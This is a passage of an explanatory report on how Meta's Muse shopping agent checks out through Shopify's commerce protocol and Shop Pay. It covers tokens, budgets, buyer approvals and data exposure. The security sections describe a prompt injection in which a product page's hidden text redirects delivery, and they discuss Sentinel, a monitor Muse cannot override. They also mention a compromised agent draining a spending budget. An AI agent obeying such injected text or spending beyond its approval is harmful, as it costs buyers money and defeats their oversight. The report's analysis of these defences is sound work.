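The agent then chooses a variant, in this case a size 9 in one colour. It sends the product's ID with the selected options and receives the ID of the matching variant. Shopify shows a similar request for a product in black. If "size 9" could mean a men's or a women's size, the agent should ask the user, because both are valid products and the store's system can't catch a wrong choice.

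Next, the agent can put the shoes in a cart. It sends the variant's ID and a quantity of one, and the store returns a cart ID and an estimated total. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* advises developers to use a cart while the buyer is still deciding, because Shopify limits checkout requests more strictly than cart requests. An agent buying a single pair of shoes can go straight to checkout.

### Opening a checkout session

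When the user is ready to buy, the agent sends the store a request to create a checkout session, the record of one purchase from one merchant. The request includes either the cart's ID or the variant and quantity. Without a cart, the agent must also send the currency and the buyer's email address or phone number.

The store returns a session ID, the items, the total so far and the session's status. It also sends links to its terms and privacy policy, the session's expiry time, and usually a link for the buyer to finish the purchase on the merchant's page. If the store doesn't set an expiry time, UCP's default is six hours.

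A session started from a cart takes its items from that cart, but the agent has to send any discount codes again. If the agent accidentally repeats the request to start the session, Shopify returns the cart's existing unfinished session instead of opening a second one.

Every session has one of six statuses:

| Status | Meaning | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Some information is missing or wrong | Corrects it and updates the session |
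| `requires_escalation` | The buyer must enter or review something in person | Sends the buyer to the merchant's page |
| `ready_for_complete` | The session has all the information an order needs | Places the order, if it has permission, or sends the buyer to the merchant's page |
| `complete_in_progress` | The merchant has accepted the request and is processing it | Waits, helps with any outstanding check, and asks for the status again |
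| `completed` | The order exists | Gives the user the order details |
| `canceled` | The session is invalid or has expired | Starts a new session if the user still wants the item |

The session for the shoes starts as `incomplete` because it has no shipping address yet. The store's reply includes a subtotal of 8900 and a warning that a shipping address is required.

### Address, delivery and the final total

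The agent updates the session with the user's name and address, and selects a delivery option. The store adds $6.00 for delivery and $7.12 for tax, and returns the new total:

8900 + 600 + 712 = 10212

When nothing else is missing, the status changes to `ready_for_complete`. The store's system does the arithmetic, so the agent doesn't need the tax rate or the merchant's delivery prices, but it must convert the result back into dollars before showing it to the user.

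Each update replaces the whole session, so the agent has to send every detail that should stay in the order, even when the user has changed only one. If it sends only the address, the order loses the shoes and the buyer's email address.

The total can also depend on something the user has told the agent, such as membership in the store's loyalty scheme, which might earn a discount. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, a store can apply such a discount provisionally but must verify the membership before completing the order. If it can't, the agent has to withdraw the claim or provide better proof. Withdrawing the claim would raise the price, so the agent would need to show the user the new total.

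Some products come with warnings, such as a list of allergens, that the agent must display beside the item. The agent can't hide or shorten these. If it can't display them properly, it must send the buyer to the merchant's page. This could affect Muse more in WhatsApp than in its own app, since Meta has less control over how a chat message looks.

### Finding a payment method both sides support

In UCP, each payment method has a payment handler, a published set of rules for using that method. Shopify publishes the handler for Shop Pay, and Google publishes the one for Google Pay. A new payment company can publish its own without waiting for a change to UCP.

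The merchant and the agent each publish a profile listing the features and payment handlers they support. The merchant's profile is at a standard address on its website, and the agent includes a link to its own profile in each request. The merchant's system compares the two profiles and keeps what they have in common, choosing the newest version both support. Shopify likens this to how a web browser and a website agree on a language or file format.

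Shopify lists the payment handlers in a merchant's profile, so the merchant doesn't have to write that part. If the shoe store's profile includes Shop Pay and Google Pay and the agent supports only Shop Pay, Shop Pay is the handler they have in common.

But the profile shows only what the store can accept in general. According to Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, Shop Pay's availability depends on the buyer's country, the currency, the contents of the cart, the merchant's settings and the state of the checkout. So the agent must look for Shop Pay in the store's latest checkout response, and look again whenever the items, destination, delivery option or total changes.

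For example, Shop Pay might be available when the user first enters a US address for the shoes. If they then change the address to a relative's abroad, the store's next response may omit Shop Pay. An agent that checked only the profile, or only the first response, would try to pay with a method the store could no longer accept for that order.

Shop Pay can also be missing from the start. The shopping app STAASH reported on Shopify's developer forum that two Indian merchants it worked with offered agents only card payments and Google Pay.

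### Approval and completion

The agent now has a total of $102.12 and a working payment method. Shopify's general guidance to agent developers is to place an order only after the buyer reviews and confirms it, although a buyer can also approve some spending in advance with a budget.

To place the order, the agent sends the session's ID, the selected Shop Pay payment option and a unique code called an idempotency key, which prevents a duplicate order if the agent has to repeat the request. The message doesn't include a card number. The merchant collects the $102.12 from the buyer's Shop wallet, usually with a Shop Token that stands in for the card.

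If the payment goes through immediately, the store returns `completed` with an order number and a link to the order page. The merchant must also send the buyer a confirmation email. Neither side can change a completed session, and the agent should use the order number as proof of purchase.

If the card company declines the payment, the store still sends the agent a normal response, with a message inside explaining the problem. An agent that checked only whether its request had reached the store could tell the user that the shoes were on their way when no order existed. After reading the message, the agent can ask the user for another card or payment method.

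Shopify requires a separate permission for an agent to track orders, and shows the agent only the orders it placed itself. Even if the agent can't track an order, the user can follow it through the merchant's email or order page.

### Shopify's permission

Most agents can't place an order themselves through direct UCP, even when the session is ready. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* explains that an agent's access depends on how it identifies itself. An anonymous agent can search and build carts. An agent that signs its requests cryptographically can also open a checkout session. Only an agent with a Shopify access token that carries a specific permission can complete a purchase.

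Developers have struggled to get this permission. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a developer posting as Peter_Amadon described a gifting service that could do everything except complete the order. A Shopify employee replied that the company grants access case by case and has no public application process or waiting list.

The employee also confirmed that when an agent tries to complete an order, Shopify checks that the agent's token has the required permission and that the merchant has enabled the agent's channel. Merchants can enable channels only for agents that Shopify has approved for direct checkout.

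Another developer in the thread, Manil Uppal, tested a checkout at a real store. The order came to $20.54, including delivery and tax, and reached `ready_for_complete`. When Uppal's agent tried to pay, the status changed to `requires_escalation`, and the store returned a message that the checkout was ineligible for completion by an agent. Uppal was not charged. The Shopify employee explained that `ready_for_complete` describes only the information in the session and doesn't mean the agent has permission to place the order.

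Meta probably has this permission if Muse uses UCP directly, because Shopify would have little reason to give merchants a direct-checkout setting for an agent it hadn't approved. The setting alone doesn't show that Muse can complete orders yet.

Another Shopify rule could make it difficult for Muse to complete purchases while the user is away. An agent with an access token must send the buyer's IP address with every cart or checkout request. Shopify accepts no substitute, and says that a request from a scheduled job with no buyer present, for example, will fail. Suppose a user asks Muse to buy shoes when the price falls below $80, then closes the app. Under the general rule, Muse would need a valid IP address for the user when the price drops. Meta may have a way around this, or Shopify may apply different rules to Meta.

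### Missing information and handover

When a session isn't ready, the store sends the agent messages that describe the problem and indicate whether the agent can fix it. For example, if the user's address has no postal code, the store returns `incomplete` with a message that identifies the missing field. The agent can fill in the field from details it already has, or ask the user, and then update the session.

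The store uses a different type of message when the buyer must step in. It may need something the agent can't send, such as a choice of delivery time or proof of age. Or the order may be complete but need the buyer's review, perhaps because it is unusually expensive or their first from that store. Shopify also requires a review when the buyer hasn't agreed to use that AI service for purchases.

In these cases, the status is `requires_escalation`, and the store must provide a link to its checkout. The agent should first fix anything it can, so the buyer has less to do there. The link opens the same purchase with the shoes and address already in place. An agent without permission to complete orders uses this link for every sale.

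The buyer may be able to stay in the agent's app. Shopify's *Complete checkout* shows developers how to display the merchant's checkout inside their own app, where the buyer can complete steps such as an age check. Meta hasn't said whether Muse does this or opens the store's page separately.

Anyone who has the link can reach the buyer's checkout, so Shopify tells developers to share it only with that buyer and keep it out of their records. Developers should also check that the link uses a secure connection, but they shouldn't reject it because it leads to an unfamiliar domain. Depending on the store, the link can go to the merchant's own site, a Shopify address or Shop Pay.

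If the shoes sell out before the agent opens a session, the store may have no items to put in it. The store then returns an error instead of a session, and the agent has to choose another pair or store.

### When the bank asks for a check

3-D Secure is an extra identity check for online card payments. The cardholder usually confirms the payment in their bank's app or enters a code, which the agent can't do for them.

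If the $102.12 payment needs this check, the store accepts the order request but doesn't create an order yet. It returns `complete_in_progress` with a link to a Shop Pay page, where the buyer completes the check. Meanwhile, the agent keeps requesting the latest status from the store. The agent can't assume the order has gone through as soon as the buyer finishes, because the store may need time to receive the result.

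This works only if the agent has declared in its profile that it supports the check. Otherwise, the store returns `requires_escalation`, and the buyer finishes on the merchant's page.

While the order is in progress, the agent can't change the items or address, or try to pay again. If the buyer can't complete the check, the agent should try to hand the checkout over to them before it tries to cancel. The order might still go through while the cancellation is on its way, so the agent shouldn't tell the buyer the order is cancelled until the store returns `canceled`.

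Someone who gives Muse a job and closes the app could also miss its notification about the check, and the session could expire before they respond to the bank. The agent would then have to start again, and the price or stock might have changed.

### Repeating a request without paying twice

If the connection fails just after the agent sends the order, the agent can't tell whether the store charged the buyer $102.12 or never received the request. If it simply tried again, the buyer could pay for two pairs of shoes.

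The idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment. The agent first checks the session's current status, which may show that the order has gone through. If the status doesn't make this clear, the agent can resend the identical request with the same key. A store that has already processed that key returns the earlier result without collecting the payment again.

The agent must reuse the same key for this retry, because the store would treat a new key as a new attempt to pay. It needs a new key only when the first attempt has clearly failed and the session has returned to `ready_for_complete`, for example after the buyer chooses another card.

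The key protects against repeated messages, but it can't stop an agent from placing the same order twice by mistake. If the agent lost track of the purchase and opened a new session for the same shoes, it would also create a new key. The store would have two valid orders, and nothing in the messages would show that the user wanted only one.

### A basket from two merchants

If the user also wants socks from another store, the agent has to open a second checkout session there, even if the user asked for both at once. The $102.12 covers only the shoes. The second session has its own delivery charge, tax, payment options and idempotency key.

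One order can succeed while the other fails. The first store might accept the order for the shoes just as the second runs out of socks. The agent can't then undo the first purchase by cancelling its session, because a completed session is final. An agent can reduce this risk by getting both sessions to `ready_for_complete` before it pays for either, although the socks could still sell out in the last few seconds.

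The user may be able to approve the purchases at once. Shopify offers developers a Shop Pay component that can show several checkouts together and return a separate token for each. Each merchant then takes its own payment, so the user may see two charges on their card statement and get two confirmation emails.

Some apps already hide part of this from users. A developer in the forum thread, Charles_Marsh, described a shopping app that keeps products from several Shopify merchants in one cart and splits them into separate checkouts when the buyer is ready. Shopify is also working on a Universal Cart for products from different merchants, but developers have to join a waiting list to try it.

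## What payment and identity details Shop Pay handles

When an AI agent pays with Shop Pay, Shopify keeps the buyer's card number and gives the agent a way to pay without it. The agent and the merchant still learn a lot about the buyer, including where they live and what they bought.

Shopify's specification of 25 August 2026 describes how this works for agents in general. Meta has published much less about Muse. If Muse follows Shopify's rules, Meta is the "platform", Shopify's term for the company whose service does the buying.

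### What a Shop wallet holds

A Shop account has the buyer's contact details, such as an email address or phone number, as well as the addresses and payment options in the wallet.

For each saved card, Shop Pay can send a platform the brand, the last four digits, the expiry date and the issuing bank. It can also send a picture of the card and the buyer's nickname for it. Shopify's example is a Visa card from Chase that appears as "Travel card •••• 1314". The platform doesn't receive the full card number.

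The wallet may also contain Shop Cash, a credit that shoppers earn through Shopify's rewards programme. Shoppers can use it for part of an order and pay the rest by card. For example, a buyer with $10 of Shop Cash could put it towards the $102.12 running shoes from the earlier example and pay the remaining $92.12 by card.

Shop Pay Installments spreads the cost of a purchase over several payments. The buyer takes out a plan for a particular order, so it isn't a stored balance like Shop Cash. In Shopify's format, the platform receives only a label for the plan, which shows that the buyer is paying over time but doesn't include the repayment terms.

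### Identity linking

Identity linking lets a buyer connect their Shop account to an agent once, instead of entering their details for every order. It uses OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. The buyer signs in with Shop and approves the access the agent requests. The agent then gets an access token, which represents this permission, so it doesn't need the buyer's passkey or login code.

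The same sign-in can work at many stores. In Shopify's developer instructions, Shop acts as the identity provider, which means it confirms the buyer's identity to individual merchants. Each store has its own authorization server, which issues tokens for that store. The agent can use its Shop token to get a store's token, so the buyer doesn't have to sign in again. UCP makes this step optional, and an agent can always ask the buyer to sign in with the store directly.

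The buyer can give the agent access to the wallet and let it identify them to merchants. If they approve both, the store's checkout response includes their saved addresses and payment options. UCP also lets account linking cover loyalty benefits, wishlists and order history, but Shopify shows an agent only the orders that agent placed. Agents can shop for people who haven't linked an account, but they have to get the address and payment some other way.

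Shopify limits how long an access token lasts, but doesn't state the limit in the specification. The connection may last longer than the token, because many OAuth services also issue a longer-lasting token that an app can exchange for a new access token. A buyer might not have to sign in again for months.

Meta promises that people can disconnect any service from Muse whenever they want. Disconnecting a Shop account should stop Muse from using the wallet for new orders, but it wouldn't erase past orders, because merchants keep their own records. Neither company appears to have published instructions for disconnecting the account.

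### Two ways to get a Shop Token

A Shop Token lets a merchant collect payment from the wallet. A platform can get one by showing the buyer a Shop Pay window or by using identity linking.

The platform embeds the window, called the Shop Pay Element, in its own checkout. For the running shoes, the user would see it inside the agent's app and confirm the order there. The window then returns a token, which the agent passes unchanged to the store, and the store redeems it with Shop Pay.

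Before the store charges the buyer, Shop Pay compares the checkout with the one the buyer confirmed. Five details have to match:

- the checkout's ID
- the currency
- the destination
- the total
- the payment option

If the store tried to collect $112.12 for the shoes instead of $102.12, Shop Pay would reject the charge. The token works only once and expires if unused. The five checks Shopify lists don't cover the items, so a checkout that swapped the shoes for a different pair at the same price could still pass. The buyer would have to spot the mistake in the order confirmation.

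With identity linking, the agent doesn't need a new token from the buyer for each order. It presents its access token to the store, and the store responds with a list of the payment options in the wallet, each with an ID. To pay, the agent sends back the ID of the chosen card, and the store's system finds that card's token. Shopify doesn't allow the store to include the card's token in a response, so the agent never receives it in this exchange.

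The agent can use the same card for later orders. Shopify ties this access to one buyer and one platform, and prohibits platforms from using a buyer's access token for anyone else or sharing it between sessions. The buyer may have to approve each purchase unless they have set a spending budget.

No source shows which method Muse uses. The embedded window would suit a purchase in the Muse app, where Meta controls the screen, but would be harder to fit into a WhatsApp chat. Identity linking would suit an agent that keeps working while its user is away. Meta could also support both.

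Smaller developers have had trouble getting access to the one-time method. In the Shopify developer forum thread *Looking for Shop Pay delegated payment client_id for UCP*, a developer of a customer-service platform reported that self-service registration wasn't open yet. This probably didn't delay Meta, which has a partnership with Shopify.

Shop Pay can also pay merchants that don't accept Shop Tokens. It creates a payment credential from the wallet, which the merchant runs through its own payment processor. Muse shouldn't need this method at a Shopify store that offers Shop Pay.

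### What a thief could do with each

A thief who stole the one-time token for the shoes could do little with it. Shop Pay would decline the payment if the thief changed the delivery address or tried to use the token at another store, and the token stops working once the store has redeemed it. At worst, the thief could complete the order the buyer had already confirmed, and the shoes would go to the buyer's home.

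Reusable access is more valuable to a thief because it lasts beyond one purchase. A saved card's ID is useless on its own because the agent must present the buyer's access token with it. But a thief with a working access token might be able to open a checkout and read the buyer's home address and partial card details without buying anything. To spend money, the thief would also have to impersonate the authorized platform, then either get the buyer's approval or use what remained of a spending budget.

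These limits help less if an attacker takes control of the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, a product page could contain hidden instructions to send the shoes to a different address. The agent's request would still come from the right platform on behalf of the right buyer, so the token would look normal. With the embedded window, the buyer could notice the address before confirming. With reusable access, the buyer's protection depends on whether the order needs their approval.

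*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and tried to limit the damage. Meta pays researchers up to $130,000 for demonstrating a prompt injection that affects one user.

### Who receives what

The table covers a Shop Pay purchase from a Shopify store, assuming Muse follows Shopify's general rules. "Meta's systems" means everything Meta runs for Muse, including the user's virtual machine but not the model. "Unsettled" means no source contains the answer.

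| Detail | Muse's model | Meta's systems | Shop Pay | Merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full card number | No, according to Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Last four digits | Unsettled | Yes with identity linking, otherwise unsettled | Yes | Unsettled |
| Issuing bank | Unsettled | Yes with identity linking if Shop Pay knows it, otherwise unsettled | Yes, if known | Unsettled |
| Delivery address | Unsettled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
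| Email address | Unsettled | Yes, unless Muse uses a phone number instead | Yes | Yes |
| Items | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Shopify's checkout | Yes |
| Total | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With identity linking, the store's response to the agent includes the card's last four digits and the bank's name. Shopify runs the checkout for its merchants, so its system produces that response, and the specification doesn't establish whether a merchant's staff can look up those details afterwards.

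Muse's model must have the item details, because it searches for items and chooses between them. It probably also has the total, since it has to check the user's budget and ask for approval. It is less clear whether the model has the address. If the user has told Muse where they live, the model has it whatever Shop Pay does. Otherwise, Meta could fill it in from the wallet without showing it to the model.

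The table also leaves out any other information the user has given Muse. If someone saves a card in Muse to use at other stores, Meta has the card details even if they always use Shop Pay at Shopify stores.

### Does Muse really have "no visibility" into payment methods?

Meta promises in its launch post that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". This is believable if it means that the model can't read card numbers. But through Shopify's identity linking, the platform can receive a card's brand, last four digits, expiry date and issuing bank, which conflicts with the promise if it means that no part of Muse receives any card information.

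Meta's explanation is more consistent with the narrower meaning. Meta also says that credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Stripe was more careful in describing Link, the wallet Muse had at launch. It promised that Muse never sees the user's "underlying payment details". Under that wording, Muse could still know which card the user chose.

A platform can receive these details without passing them to the model, and Muse's model receives only what the surrounding software gives it. Sheasha describes each user's virtual machine as having two separate areas. Muse's main software and the tools it runs are in one, which handles untrusted material such as web pages. The more sensitive data and the security services are in the other.

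A program outside the agent's area could therefore receive the store's response, show the user "Travel card •••• 1314" on a button, and give the model only the card's ID. When the user taps the button, the program would send that ID to the store. The model could arrange the whole purchase without any data showing that the card was a Visa from Chase.

But Meta hasn't shown that Muse handles Shop Pay this way. Muse could instead pass the card's label to the model, so that a user could choose a card by typing "use my travel card". Sheasha also notes that limited data leaves the virtual machine when Muse needs the model to process something. That data could include a card label in the conversation.

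Muse's model might also see partial card details if Muse opened a Shop Pay page in its browser and read the page to decide what to do next. Meta's promise about secure storage covers passwords that people type into that browser themselves. Meta could hide the card details from the model, but its launch post doesn't mention this.

Other parts of Muse may handle details, such as those in a payment message, that the model never reads. One is Sentinel, a separate Meta agent that controls what leaves the machine. According to SiliconANGLE, it checks whether a policy authorizes outgoing data and asks the user if none does.

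Users with Shop Pay in Muse could partly test whether card details reach the model. If Muse could correctly name the last four digits of a card the user had never mentioned, those digits must have reached the model. A refusal would prove less, since Meta could have instructed the model not to reveal them.

A card's last four digits and the bank's name can make a scam more convincing, even though they aren't enough to charge the card. A caller who knows that someone has a Chase card ending in 1314 and bought running shoes yesterday could plausibly pretend to be from the bank. This is a good reason to keep such details away from an agent that reads unfamiliar websites.

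### What Meta does with the data it holds

Meta promises not to share Muse conversations or the data in a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) calls the company's focus on privacy a major shift for a business built on extensive use of customer data.

The promise about advertising doesn't stop Meta from using the data in other ways. Axios reports that, by default, Meta can use what people ask its models, though users can turn this off. Meta says in a post that users can opt out of having their interactions train its AI models. A request for "running shoes, size 9, under $120" could become training data unless the user has opted out. Neither statement mentions Shop Pay, so it's unclear whether an order's address and total count as part of an interaction.

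Booth (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, reports that Muse's internal instructions have it map users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and share anonymized insights across its system. A gift order could add to this map because it links the user to another person's name and address. Booth's findings concern Muse in general and aren't evidence that it uses Shop Pay orders this way.

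The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy advocacy group, also criticises Muse's data collection in the title of its *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*.

Meta lets people tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. That could remove a shoe size from its memory, but the merchant and Shopify would still have the order.

### Muse Confidential VM

The planned Muse Confidential VM, a version of the virtual machine that only the user could unlock, would replace some of these promises with encryption. Until it is available, users have to trust Meta to follow its policy against looking inside.

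No announcement of its release had appeared by early December 2026. Axios reported in September that Meta aimed to release it by the end of the year.

Confidential VM would help Shop Pay users if Muse keeps their order history or access tokens inside the virtual machine, but it would help less if Meta handles Shop Pay on other servers. Encrypting the machine doesn't automatically protect information that leaves it, such as text sent to the model or an address sent to a shop. Shopify and the merchant would receive the same details as before.

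### How purchases could still reach Meta's ad systems

A merchant could report a Muse order to Meta's advertising business even if Meta never takes data from the user's virtual machine. Many online shops already report their sales to Meta to measure their advertising on Facebook and Instagram. They can do this with code on their web pages and with Meta's Conversions API, which sends the information directly from one server to another.

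Suppose the shoe store does this. It has the buyer's email address, the items and the total because it needs them to fill the order. It could send Meta a record of the $102.12 running shoe purchase with a scrambled version of the email address. Meta scrambles its own users' addresses the same way and looks for a match. The scrambling hides the address from outsiders but doesn't stop Meta from connecting the purchase to an Instagram account. Meta could then credit the sale to an ad or use it to choose which ads the buyer sees next.

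If the merchant sent Meta its own sales records, that wouldn't necessarily break Meta's promise, which covers conversations and data in the virtual machine. The merchant could do this even if the buyer never visited the store's website, because it has the order and Shopify's server-to-server events.

As a sales channel for Shopify's merchants, Meta might also keep its own record of each order outside the virtual machine. It isn't clear that the promise would cover that record. There is no evidence that Meta uses such records for advertising, but its public wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

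There is no evidence that merchants have sent Muse orders to Meta's ad systems. Shopify could leave these orders out of the reports it helps merchants send, or Meta could discard them when they arrive, but neither company appears to have announced that it does so. Meta has a setting that lets people disconnect their accounts from the activity other businesses report, but it hasn't explained whether the setting would cover a purchase made by Muse.

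## How the buyer approves a purchase

Muse requests the user's approval before every purchase, and no source describes a way to turn this off. Shop Pay lets a buyer either approve each order or allow an agent to spend up to a set amount without further approval. Meta runs the first check and Shopify runs the second, and nothing suggests that approval given to one company applies to the other.

### Muse's question before it buys

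Meta treats a purchase as a sensitive action, like sending an email. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

For other tasks, users can give Muse broader permission, which Axios says can cover a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Someone could presumably let Muse send emails for a week without checking each one. The same system could in principle let Muse spend money for a week, but the rule GeekRadar reports would not allow this. GeekRadar's account is also more recent and specifically about purchases. It relies on Meta's UK announcements, but Meta made the same promise in more general terms at the US launch.

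Meta's launch post doesn't specify what the approval request shows. GeekRadar advises shoppers to check the item, seller and delivery date before approving, when they can still fix a mistake by editing the basket. Checking the total alone isn't enough, because the wrong size usually costs the same as the right one.

The approval request would be more reliable if Meta's software copied the item and total directly from the store's checkout than if Muse's model wrote them. A model that has misread the product page would repeat its mistake in the request, and an attacker who has manipulated the model could make it describe a different order. It is unclear from the launch post which method Muse uses.

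### Sentinel

Sentinel, the separate Meta agent that controls Muse's access to the internet, can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. Sheasha writes that Muse can't override Sentinel. This matters because Muse can build its own tools and edit itself, so a rule that existed only in its instructions might not last. Muse can also run scheduled jobs and start subagents, which work on parts of a task. Their messages to the outside world also have to go through Sentinel.

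Approving a purchase differs from approving a message because a purchase can involve several steps. To buy the running shoes from the earlier example, Muse might search for them, open a checkout, send the delivery address and place the order. If Sentinel required approval for every step, the user would get four requests.

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. Meta designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to let lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorized them. Sentinel therefore probably allows a product search but holds the order until the user approves it, though Meta hasn't published its rules for Shop Pay.

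A store needs the delivery address to calculate delivery and tax, so Muse has to send it before it can show the user a final total of $102.12. A user who then refuses the purchase has still given the store their address. Sentinel could ask separately for permission to share the address, or it could treat the request for shoes as permission, but no source shows which it does.

Other safety software runs outside the part of the machine where Muse works. Sheasha describes models and classifiers that inspect what goes into and comes out of Muse's main model, partly to find prompt injections. These might catch a manipulated order before the user gets a request to approve it. They are less likely to catch an ordinary mistake, such as the wrong colour, because the order would not look like an attack. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

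### The record of actions

Muse's log of past actions also shows what the agent plans to do, according to Meta, and GeekRadar reports that it records permissions too.

The planned actions are the more useful part for shopping, because a user who notices Muse is about to order a second pair of shoes can still stop it. The log may also remind people of forgotten jobs. GeekRadar points out that a standing request, such as a gift search, can continue long after the chat where it began.

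Users can also take control of Muse's browser or stop the task. This helps when Muse is filling in a store's web pages. It would help less with direct checkout, where there may be no page to watch. For those orders, users would have to rely on the log and the approval request.

### Approving one purchase in Shop Pay

Buyers also approve each order by default in Shop Pay. According to Shop's help page for personal agents, the agent prepares a checkout with the buyer's name, contact details, address and items, and the buyer reviews it and follows a link to pay.

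Shopify's newer services for agents keep this step. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports this for agents in a shopper's browser, and *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (EconoTimes) describes a similar arrangement for Shop MCP.

Under Shopify's specification, an agent with lasting access to a Shop wallet can also ask the buyer to approve a particular purchase through Shop Pay. The agent includes the approval's ID when it places the order, and the merchant uses the ID to complete the payment. The buyer doesn't have to link their account again, and the approval covers only that purchase.

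### Paying without approval

A buyer can also let an agent spend a set amount without asking each time. Shop's help page gives these steps for the Shop app:

1. Tap the Account icon, then Settings, then Connections.
2. Choose the agent.
3. Turn on "Pay without approval".
4. Choose a monthly, weekly or total budget.
5. Pick one of the suggested amounts or enter another.

The setting is optional, and the buyer can turn it off at any time. The same screen shows how much of the budget is left. The agent also has access to the spending limit, so it can check in advance whether an order is likely to fall within it.

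Shop first tries the card the buyer used last. If that payment fails, it tries the other valid cards in the wallet. If they all fail, the checkout fails and the agent receives a message. The budget limits the amount but doesn't determine which card is charged, so a personal order could end up on a work card kept in the same wallet.

Shopify's developer specification instead attaches the budget to a payment option, such as a particular Visa card, which the agent selects when it pays. The specification doesn't cover trying other cards if the first one fails, so an agent that follows it might have to choose another option or ask the buyer.

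An agent that pays without approval also accepts the store's return and cancellation policies on the buyer's behalf. Shop suggests telling the agent not to buy from stores that don't accept returns. Shop Pay enforces the budget itself, but an instruction like this works only if the agent follows it.

### Monthly, weekly or total?

The help page lists three kinds of budget, but Shopify's specification of 25 August 2026 supports only monthly renewal. The help page has no date, so Shopify may have dropped the other choices without updating it. The two documents may also cover different systems, since the help page is about the Shop skill for personal agents and the specification is for companies that build on UCP.

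A total budget might still be compatible with the specification, because it never renews and Shopify could leave the renewal field empty. A weekly budget couldn't work this way, because it renews and the field accepts only "monthly". Developers who use UCP should therefore expect monthly budgets. Someone using the Shop skill should rely on the options shown in their own app.

An agent with a total budget of $100 has to stop after spending $100, but one with a monthly budget of $100 could spend $1,200 in a year if the buyer forgot about the setting.

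### The specification's example

Shopify's example is a saved card with a monthly budget of $802.72, of which $401.36 remains. The store's response gives these amounts in cents, as 80272 and 40136, along with the date and time of the next renewal.

The $102.12 order for the running shoes fits within the remaining budget, so the agent can place it without further approval. This leaves:

40136 − 10212 = 29924

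The agent now has $299.24 to spend before the budget renews. If it next tries to place a $320 order, it will be $20.76 short. It can ask the buyer to approve that purchase, find something cheaper or wait for the renewal.

The agent has to compare the budget with the final total, not the price on the product page. Suppose it finds a $285 jacket with the same $6 delivery charge and 8% tax rate as the shoes. The tax is $22.80, so the total comes to $313.80 and the jacket no longer fits the budget.

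The budget limits total spending, not the size of each order. Before it bought the shoes, the agent could have spent the whole $401.36 on one item. Neither the help page nor the specification mentions a separate limit for each purchase or a way to restrict the budget to certain stores or products. A buyer who wants Muse or another agent to buy only printer paper can't set that restriction through the budget.

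Even with "Pay without approval", the agent may need the buyer's help to finish an order within the budget. Shop Pay can require an identity check, such as 3-D Secure, and the specification doesn't exempt orders within a budget.

### How the two approvals could combine

A Shop Pay budget wouldn't by itself stop Muse from asking. The budget authorizes a payment from the wallet, while Meta's rule determines whether Muse may place the order at all. If Muse supported budgets and kept its present rule, the example orders would need these approvals:

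| Order | Approval in Muse | Approval in Shop Pay |
|---|---|---|
| $102.12, no budget | Yes | Yes |
| $102.12, with $401.36 left | Yes | No |
| $320, with $299.24 left | Yes | Yes |

Meta could show the Shop Pay window inside Muse and count the buyer's confirmation there as approval for both Meta and Shop Pay. In WhatsApp, the buyer might instead approve the order in the chat and then open Shop Pay to confirm the payment.

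When a budget covers the order, the user sees the total only when Muse asks for approval. Unlike a one-time token, the budget might still cover the order if the store raised the price after the user approved it, so Muse would need to detect the change and ask again.

No source shows that budgets work in Muse. Shop's help page names only OpenClaw and Hermes as examples, the specification doesn't name any agent, and Meta's launch post doesn't mention budgets. A user could look for Muse under Connections in the Shop app. A "Pay without approval" switch for Muse there would be good evidence that Shopify supports budgets for it, but Meta could still require its own approval.

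There is more evidence that Shop Pay itself has reached Muse. On 24 November, after the reports that described the feature as still to come, GeekRadar wrote that shoppers could use their stored Shop Pay details on sites that support it. The article is about the UK, not the US, and doesn't describe a completed order. It could also be referring to Muse using the Shop Pay button on a store's website, which wouldn't require direct checkout.

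### Approving every order or setting a budget

Approving every order takes time, and the delay can make the buyer miss a purchase. If a buyer asks the agent to buy shoes when the price falls below $80 and it drops overnight, the last pair in their size may sell before they wake up to approve the order. A budget could help if it lets the agent place orders while the buyer is away. It could also save effort on small, repeated purchases, such as printer paper, where the buyer has little to check.

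It is less clear that approvals prevent many mistakes. Someone who gets several requests a day may tap "yes" without reading them, which is the problem Meta's executives described. This is probably less common with purchases, because most people buy things less often than they send emails and are more careful when money is involved. But a user who has just approved five harmless actions may not look closely at the sixth, even if it is a purchase.

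The drawback of a budget is that the buyer can lose more money. A buyer who approves each order can lose the price of one order through a careless tap. With a budget, a faulty or compromised agent could spend the entire remaining balance, $401.36 in Shopify's example, without the buyer doing anything. If this happened just before the monthly renewal, the agent could spend another $802.72 minutes later, for a total of $1,204.08. Shop also treats these orders as the buyer's own, which makes them harder to dispute.

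A small budget limits this risk while keeping most of the convenience. For an agent that buys only household supplies, $50 a month may be enough, and more expensive orders would still need approval.

Because Meta requires Muse to ask before every purchase, a budget would currently save the user at most the second confirmation, in Shop Pay. That confirmation is also the more useful one if Muse has made a mistake or someone has manipulated it, because Shop Pay checks the order independently of Muse. Unless Meta relaxes its requirement, Muse users have more to lose than to gain by turning on "Pay without approval".

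## How Muse pays at other stores, and why Amazon blocks it

At stores without Shop Pay, Muse can pay with Link, the Stripe wallet it has had since launch. Link works at far more stores than Shop Pay, but a store can still refuse to let Muse use its website, as Amazon has done since 20 September 2026.

### Link's wallet for agents

Like Shop Pay, Link lets shoppers save a payment method once and reuse it at any business that accepts Link. Stripe says Link has more than 300 million users worldwide. Earlier in 2026, Stripe introduced a version of Link that lets AI agents spend on a person's behalf. Stripe has also announced this version for two other products, Grok Bot and Instinct, so it isn't exclusive to Meta.

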